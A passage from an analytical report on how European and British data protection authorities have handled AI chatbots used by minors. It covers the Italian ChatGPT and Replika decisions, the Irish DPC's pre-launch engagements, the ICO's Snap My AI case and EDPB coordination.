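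The Garante's reasoning on the legal basis for minors' data is harder to follow. When it opened the case, it considered that a contract could not be the basis. In the final decision, it dropped the charge about minors' consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not have to identify a basis for processing that it presumably did not carry out. Yet a few paragraphs earlier, the Garante had found that Luka systematically processed minors' data. Article 6 contains no exception for users whom the terms exclude. The British regulator later took the opposite view and fined Reddit, partly for having no legal basis for processing the data of children its terms banned.

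Luka also argued that users who volunteer details about their health or sex life thereby give explicit consent. The Garante's final decision does not address this argument because the formal charges, unlike the emergency order, did not cite Article 9, which covers sensitive data. The Cologne court rejected much the same argument in September 2026 in a case about Snapchat's chatbot.

#### The defects in the later age gate

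The Garante tested the age gate that Luka had since introduced and found three weaknesses:

- After registering with a false birth date, a child could enter the real one in her profile and keep her access. Luka did not check the change.
- The 24-hour pause after a refusal did not work in a browser's private mode. A rejected child could register at once with another email address, even an invented one.
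- The app reacted to signs of a user's age only if she stated unambiguously that she was under 18. It then asked her to confirm that she was over 18.

Luka could fix each of these defects without scanning passports. In the first case, it already held a date of birth showing that the user was a minor and only had to act on it. The last defect is arguably worse than no reaction at all, because it invites a 14-year-old who has just given their real age to change it.

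The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the age gate and the remaining faults in its privacy policy, which was still available only in English. The EDPB's summary of the case gives the fine as €5 million. The Garante is withholding the section that explains how it calculated the fine while Luka's court challenge is pending. Its web page on the case still lists the challenge as pending but gives no date.

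The Court of Rome's reasoning in favour of OpenAI would help Luka only if Luka could prove that it had a real Dutch establishment before 10 April 2025. Otherwise, every national authority remained competent for its own territory.

#### The separate inquiry into training

Along with the fine, the Garante announced a second inquiry into the legal bases for processing personal data throughout the lifecycle of Replika's model. According to its May 2025 press release, the Garante asked Luka about the risks the company had assessed, the kinds of data it used and whether it anonymised them. The Garante has reported no result on its pages about the case.

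Luka's earlier answers show why the Italian authority asked. The company wrote that it used a database of everything users sent through the chat to create "de-identified" snippets, and refined its model with them. In the same letter, it stated that it did not use personal data provided by users to do this. Both statements can be true only if removing names and shuffling the pieces made the snippets truly anonymous, and if one ignores the processing needed to anonymise them.

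### The two cases compared

| | ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's rule for minors | From 13, with a parent's permission until 18 | Adults only |
| Emergency order | 30 March 2023 | 2 February 2023 |
| Finding on legal basis | No proof that OpenAI had chosen one for training before launch | No basis linked to a specific operation, and none given for training |
| Finding on age checks | None, so OpenAI could not prove valid contracts with minors or keep out under-13s | None, so Luka collected data that a service for adults does not need |
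| Why the charge about children's consent failed | OpenAI relied on contract | Luka did not offer the app to minors |
| Left open | Whether legitimate interests can justify training | Whether any of Luka's legal bases was valid |
| Fine | €15 million | €5 million |
| Outcome in court | Annulled, because the Garante was no longer competent | Challenge pending, according to the Garante |

### Criticisms and replies

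Neither decision gives much guidance on which legal basis suits a chatbot used by minors. The Garante punished the companies for failing to choose or explain a legal basis in time, and deferred the question of whether their later choices were right. In the ChatGPT case, it did so because it believed the Irish data protection authority should decide the question. In the Replika case, it recognised no lead authority and could have decided the question itself, but instead opened another inquiry two years after blocking the app.

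In the Garante's defence, it matters when a company chooses its legal basis. A company that writes its assessment after launch has a strong incentive to conclude that what it already does is lawful. Users also can't object to processing based on legitimate interests if nobody has told them that this is the basis.

Decision 755 also contains a careless drafting error. In the operative part, the Garante lists a violation of Article 32, on security, although its reasoning concerns Article 33, on reporting data breaches. The error did not cause the annulment, but it gives an opponent an argument in a case over a €15 million fine.

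In discussing whether OpenAI's fine was proportionate, Cross-Border Data Forum compares it with the €20 million fine given to the facial recognition company Clearview AI for what many saw as mass surveillance. OpenAI also said that the breaches had lasted only four months, and that it had received no complaints in that time and made no profit from them. The Garante replied that the breaches had ended then only because it had intervened.

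The comparison with Clearview is weaker than it seems. Clearview's €20 million fine was the GDPR's fixed maximum for companies with a smaller turnover, whereas OpenAI's fine was about 1.6% of its 2023 worldwide turnover of €948 million, and the legal maximum would have been almost €38 million. The €5.68 million for the information campaign is easier to criticise. OpenAI had run a campaign, although it was poor and lacked approval, and the Garante still fined it more than half as much for this as for the three main breaches together.

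Another complaint is that Italy acted alone. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that by March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, although several had opened investigations. The Forum calls Decision 755 the only one of its kind for the period when generative AI reached the public. This overlooks the Replika decision, which also concerns early 2023, but Italy issued that one too. A company may fairly ask why Italy finds its service unlawful when Spain, for example, apparently tolerates it.

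The GDPR provided for the Italian authority to act alone while OpenAI had no EU establishment. Cross-Border Data Forum criticizes the fine but credits the ban with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system within weeks. It doubts that OpenAI would have made such changes voluntarily.

The record only partly supports that. OpenAI had already introduced an online opt-out form for users in February 2023 and was setting up its Irish company before the ban. But the ban clearly mattered on age. The Garante found no sign that OpenAI had considered any age check before the order. A month after it, every new user had to state a date of birth, though checks by Yoti did not begin until the autumn. For parents, this was more useful than the fine, which a court later annulled.

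### What a provider needed on file at launch

Both companies lost because they had no documents showing that they had weighed children's interests, not because they had weighed them and reached the wrong result. Companies still need such documents despite the court's annulment, because Article 5(2) itself requires them to demonstrate compliance.

| Document, finished before launch | What was missing in Italy |
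|---|---|
| A dated legitimate interests assessment for training, with a part on minors | OpenAI's first draft came almost three months after launch |
| A dated and signed DPIA covering children, including those the terms exclude | Luka's had no date or signature |
| A list that links each purpose to one legal basis, repeated in the privacy notice | Luka named three possible bases for everything |
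| A privacy notice in the language of each country, which users can read before they register | Both companies had one in English only |
| A note on how minors can make a valid contract in each country, and how the company records a parent's permission | OpenAI required permission but never asked about it |
| Test results for the age gate, including private browsing, changed birth dates and users who reveal their age in the chat | Luka's gate failed on all three |
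| Proof of any EU establishment: its name, its registration and who takes the decisions there | Luka offered only a general statement |

An undated file is almost as bad as none, because the Garante could not tell whether the companies had written theirs before or after it intervened. Fennel's company could keep the version history, have a director sign each assessment, and record the date in the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. It should also write down which authority to notify if personal data leaks, so that nobody has to work this out under the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach.

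A provider that has already launched without these documents should write them now and give them the current date. Luka corrected its list of legal bases in February 2024, and the Garante ordered no further change on that point but still fined the company for the year before.

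## How Irish, British and other authorities supervise AI products used by minors

Italy's Garante intervened after ChatGPT and Replika had already reached children there. Ireland's DPC mostly tries to act earlier, by asking companies to show it new AI products before launch, reading their risk assessments and privately recommending changes. Because the DPC is the lead authority for OpenAI, Google, Meta and many other technology companies, its supervision also affects children in other EU countries, such as France and Germany.

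### How an engagement with the DPC works

In its September 2026 report on AI, the Data Protection Commission calls this work a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", meaning that companies take part voluntarily and can still change the design. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI tool that can compare flights or book a restaurant table for its user, is a typical case. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it went through these steps:

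1. In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC that it planned to launch the tool in the EU.
2. The DPC read the DPIA and other documents, then asked for a technical demonstration so that it could see the safeguards working.
3. It found that OpenAI explained the tool too poorly to users, and recommended improvements.
4. OpenAI rewrote its help page and the notices that users see at the start, which now stress that they should keep an eye on the agent.
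5. The tool launched in July 2025, and the DPC continues to monitor it.

The whole process took five months. The DPC's account of it does not mention minors, although ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13.

The DPC initiated 200 of its 352 engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, and the companies initiated the other 152. Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads* explains that the supervision team works independently of the DPC's units for complaints and inquiries. That separation probably makes companies more willing to show unfinished plans, but the DPC can still take action if an engagement points to an infringement.

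Article 36 of the GDPR requires a company to consult the regulator if its data protection impact assessment shows that a high risk remains. Otherwise, consultation is voluntary. Fennel's company could choose to ask the Data Protection Commission about its profile of weak spots, but the provider of a companion app would have to consult the regulator if it found a high remaining risk to 14-year-olds.

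The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) reports that it engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of the engagements ended in recommendations. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies and other controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter, or about a fifth of all such contact.

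The DPC names 11 of the companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. The list is incomplete, but none of the 11 specialises in companion apps. A small American developer with no office in Ireland has little reason to volunteer for an Irish review, even though its product may be riskier for a lonely teenager than LinkedIn's products.

### What the DPC asks about legal basis and children

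The DPC's report has about seven pages on legal basis, mainly on how companies use legitimate interests to justify training, and two on children. In April 2026 a DPC commissioner said that the authority can review whether AI providers apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). A provider should therefore write its assessment expecting the DPC to challenge it and, if the service admits 13-year-olds, to check how it covers them.

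Companies most often fall short on transparency. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved it. (These are presumably recommendations, since the team issues no formal rulings.) The DPC tells companies that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. Companies also should not rely on a notice that is hard to find or that belongs to a feature people don't use. A line about training on a settings page that a 13-year-old never opens would have both problems.

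Some companies believed they had good reasons to disclose little. The DPC gives the example of fraud detection, which criminals could evade if they knew how it worked. Age prediction raises the same difficulty, because a child who knows exactly which signals reveal her age can imitate an adult. But a provider can tell her that it estimates her age from her chats and hours of use without publishing the weight of each signal.

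Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) says it has secured "significant improvements" relating to children, but the summary of the *DPC AI Insights Report* gives no examples. The DPC's joint statement with Ireland's media regulator (Data Protection Commission, 2025) explains its aims more fully and refers companies to its 2021 guidance, *Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing*. Both regulators want services to match children's "evolving capacities". A single teen setting for everyone from 13 to 17 only partly meets that standard.

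### Products that changed

The annual report describes two cases in which a company limited its use of minors' data, or had already planned to:

| Product | Course of the engagement | Position of minors |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's generative AI models | LinkedIn announced its plan to the DPC in March 2025 and set early November for the start of training | Better measures to keep the data of members under 18 out of training |
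| Meta's language model | Meta paused in June 2024 at the DPC's request and sent new documents in February 2025 | The plan covered only public content shared by adults |

LinkedIn is the clearer example because the DPC itself had raised the issue of under-18s' data. The company reduced the amount of data it would use, shortened the period the data would come from, and added filters for sensitive content. Meta gave users longer notice, a simpler objection form and an explanation of how to make old posts private. The DPC required both companies to report on whether their safeguards worked.

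In both cases the DPC states that it "has not approved or found compliant" the training. This is a sensible precaution, since the regulator has seen only what the company chose to show it. But it is awkward for everyone else, because neither LinkedIn nor the parent of a 17-year-old can cite the engagement to prove whether LinkedIn's legal basis is valid.

It is also hard to tell which improvements a regulator brought about. Meta's alerts to parents whose teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI are due in Ireland by the end of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta to alert parents if teens ask AI chat bots about suicide* (2026). Lawsuits, press coverage or the company's own research could explain such a change just as well as talks with a regulator in Dublin.

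### When a company does not cooperate

In 2024, X, formerly Twitter, was using people's posts to train its chatbot Grok. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* recounts that the DPC went to the High Court and X agreed to suspend the processing. Kelly and O'Shea contrast this with Meta, which had faced similar complaints that summer and paused without a court case. The DPC's power to seek an urgent court order probably explains part of its success in private talks, since companies know it may use that power if they refuse a recommendation.

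None of the three inquiries that the DPC announced in 2025 dealt with minors who use a chatbot. One concerned X's use of public posts to train AI, and the law firm Arthur Cox still described it as ongoing a year later. The other two concerned TikTok's data transfers to China and children's health records at a Dublin hospital.

In February 2026, the DPC opened an inquiry into sexualised images of real people, some of them minors, that users created with Grok and published on X. Among other things, the DPC is examining whether X had a legal basis and carried out a DPIA. The children in this case are mainly those pictured. They may never have used Grok, so an age check at sign-up would not have protected them.

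### Snap's My AI in the United Kingdom

The British regulator, the ICO, took an approach between the Irish and Italian ones with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April. Snapchat then had 21 million monthly users in the UK. The ICO began investigating in June, according to its *Other decisions* (2024).

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its chatbot, My AI. Such a notice sets out what a regulator intends to order and lets the company respond before the order is made. The ICO (2023) provisionally found that Snap's risk assessment before My AI's launch did not adequately cover the dangers of generative AI, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. Reuters reported that the ICO could ban My AI in the UK if Snap failed to address this (*Snapchat's AI chatbot may pose privacy risk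 to children, says UK watchdog*, 2023).

Snap submitted a fifth version of its DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at an oral hearing on 14 December, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls somewhat unusual. The additions that won the ICO over indicate what the earlier versions lacked:

- a much more detailed description of each processing operation
- an analysis of how general-purpose AI differs from Snap's earlier technology, including how much more sensitive data it would bring in
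- a fuller assessment of the risks to 13- to 17-year-olds
- an explanation of how well each safeguard would work.

A second allegation was that Snap had breached Article 36 by launching My AI without consulting the ICO. It depended on a single entry in earlier versions of the DPIA, which recorded that My AI left a high risk to users aged 13 to 17. Such a risk would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap replied that the entry was a mistake and supported this with a signed witness statement. In its decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO (2024) accepted the explanation and found no breach.

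The ICO's explanation may well be right on the evidence, but it is uncomfortable. The entry concerned the new product's most vulnerable users and remained in more than one version of the DPIA. Either nobody at Snap read the document closely, or nobody thought its conclusion mattered. A company that treats its DPIA as a working document would have noticed that it was about to launch a chatbot it had rated as high-risk for teenagers.

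The ICO closed its investigation into Snap's My AI without a final enforcement notice. One of its directors said the investigation should be a "warning shot" for the industry (ICO, 2024). Snap had run My AI for almost nine months before it produced a risk assessment that met the law. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons nevertheless saw value in Snap's readiness to engage, which had satisfied the ICO on both points. The ICO later fined MediaLab, partly for having no data protection impact assessment at all.

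The British case on My AI was also narrower than its publicity suggests. Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI* points out that the ICO did not assess whether the chatbot complied with the rest of data protection law. The ICO therefore did not address Snap's legal basis, and parents could not take the closure of the case as proof that My AI was lawful. In September 2026 the Cologne court examined how Snap obtained consent for My AI and ruled against the company on sensitive data.

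### What the ICO has done since

The ICO's largest recent fines over children's data, against Reddit and MediaLab, concerned social platforms. In February 2026, it opened formal investigations into X and its sister company xAI over sexualised images generated by the AI chatbot Grok, reportedly including images of children.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also made British law more specific. It requires online services that children are likely to use to consider, when designing their processing, how best to protect and support children, whose needs differ by age. Article 25 of the EU GDPR has no such wording. In a case like My AI, the British regulator could therefore object to the chatbot's design as well as to the paperwork.

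### The Netherlands, France, Germany and Spain

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested nine companion and therapy apps and warned in February 2025 that most gave unreliable and sometimes harmful answers. In a crisis, they rarely or never referred users to professional help. The warning covered a type of product and did not establish that any provider had broken the GDPR, but it reached the public within months and parents could act on it immediately.

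France's CNIL has concentrated on research and schools. It published the survey on what young people confide to chatbots and chairs the international working group behind a resolution on AI in education. CNIL's *AI and Education* explains that the resolution takes into account the sensitivity of collecting data in schools. The resolution is not binding, but a school that wants to assign Fennel to a class could use it to question the company.

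In November 2025, Germany's authorities asked lawmakers to strengthen the GDPR's rules on children. Their request does not clarify what the current rules require of chatbot providers. Spain's AEPD has affected chatbots indirectly by fining an age-verification company whose methods a chatbot provider might have bought.

None of these four authorities has issued guidance on legal bases for chatbots used by minors that is comparable to the Belgian decision on training, which at least distinguishes ordinary chats from sensitive ones. A provider active in all four countries has to infer its obligations from a product test, a resolution, an appeal to lawmakers and a fine imposed on another organisation.

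### Coordination through the EDPB

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) runs taskforces that let national authorities compare cases, but these groups can't fine anyone or decide a case themselves. Its first taskforce on AI dealt only with ChatGPT, and its report included a questionnaire that other companies can use as a checklist, according to the law firm William Fry. In February 2025 the EDPB widened this work by creating a taskforce on AI enforcement in general.

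The Board also chose transparency as the topic of its coordinated enforcement for 2026, in which national authorities examine the same question in parallel. Information for children has to be especially clear, so if the authorities choose to examine chatbots, they could find fault with those that give 13-year-olds a notice written in legal language.

The European Data Protection Board has yet to publish its guidelines on children's data, the most important guidance still missing. It promised them in its strategy for 2024 to 2027 and listed them again in the work programme it adopted in February (EDPB, 2026), without the asterisk that marks documents already published as drafts for consultation. The Board had announced no draft by early December 2026. Even if one appears early in 2027, a consultation will follow, and the guidelines on legitimate interests took two years to go from draft to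 final version.

In the meantime, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addresses children in passing. Its draft guidelines on web scraping, for example, list avoiding minors' websites among six ways to collect less data (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). This advice does not help a provider decide whether a 15-year-old can give explicit consent alone.

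### Early talks or later fines

Early supervision protects minors sooner than fines do. A child who was 13 in September 2019, when Instagram stopped making contact details compulsory for business accounts, was 16 when the DPC imposed its fine. She was 19 when the DPC's chair, Des Hogan, told Euronews (2025) that the companies were appealing all of those cases about children's data. LinkedIn changed its plans for minors within eight months, before the training began. Acting early is especially important for AI training because a later fine can't undo it.

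It also reaches further than large-scale inquiries can. The DPC concluded four of them in 2025, with 295 staff at the end of the year, and could not have run 180 on AI products.

A formal decision, however, gives reasons that others can use. Fennel's company can read why Instagram's legal bases failed and check whether its own have the same faults. An annual report gives only a page or so on what the DPC told OpenAI about a DPIA, so a parent, competitor or court can't check whether the DPC asked for enough. The same problem affects the commitments on private messages that the DPC announced on 4 December 2026 without naming the companies.

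Private talks also require unusual trust in the regulator. One of the DPC's three commissioners, Niamh Sweeney, used to work for Meta. Hogan told Euronews that Sweeney would stay out of decisions about Meta, which is the right response to concerns about a conflict of interest. Outsiders need such assurances less when the reasoning is public, because they can judge the result for themselves.

Fines deter less than their size suggests, because under Irish law a court has to confirm each one, and an appeal can delay that for years. The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine in November 2024, and thirteen months later the High Court was still hearing preliminary questions, such as whether LinkedIn could introduce new evidence. The orders that accompany fines can work faster. Instagram and TikTok made children's accounts private by default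 after the DPC's decisions, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern*. Hogan says that companies try to follow such orders even while they appeal.

In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines relate to an authority's other corrective powers, such as reprimands and orders. A private recommendation is not one of those powers, so the guidelines probably don't cover when the DPC should move from private recommendations to an inquiry. The My AI case suggests one workable limit on private advice. If a company has already launched a product for 13-year-olds without a proper risk assessment, it is too late for pre-launch advice, and improving the assessment afterwards should reduce the penalty but not remove it.

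The DPC could keep its talks about unlaunched products private but publish more of the outcome. For each AI service open to minors, it could publish a page stating the legal basis for each purpose, what it asked the company to change for children, and which recommendations the company rejected. The Belgian authority explained its reasoning on a chatbot without naming the company, so confidentiality is a weak reason to publish nothing.
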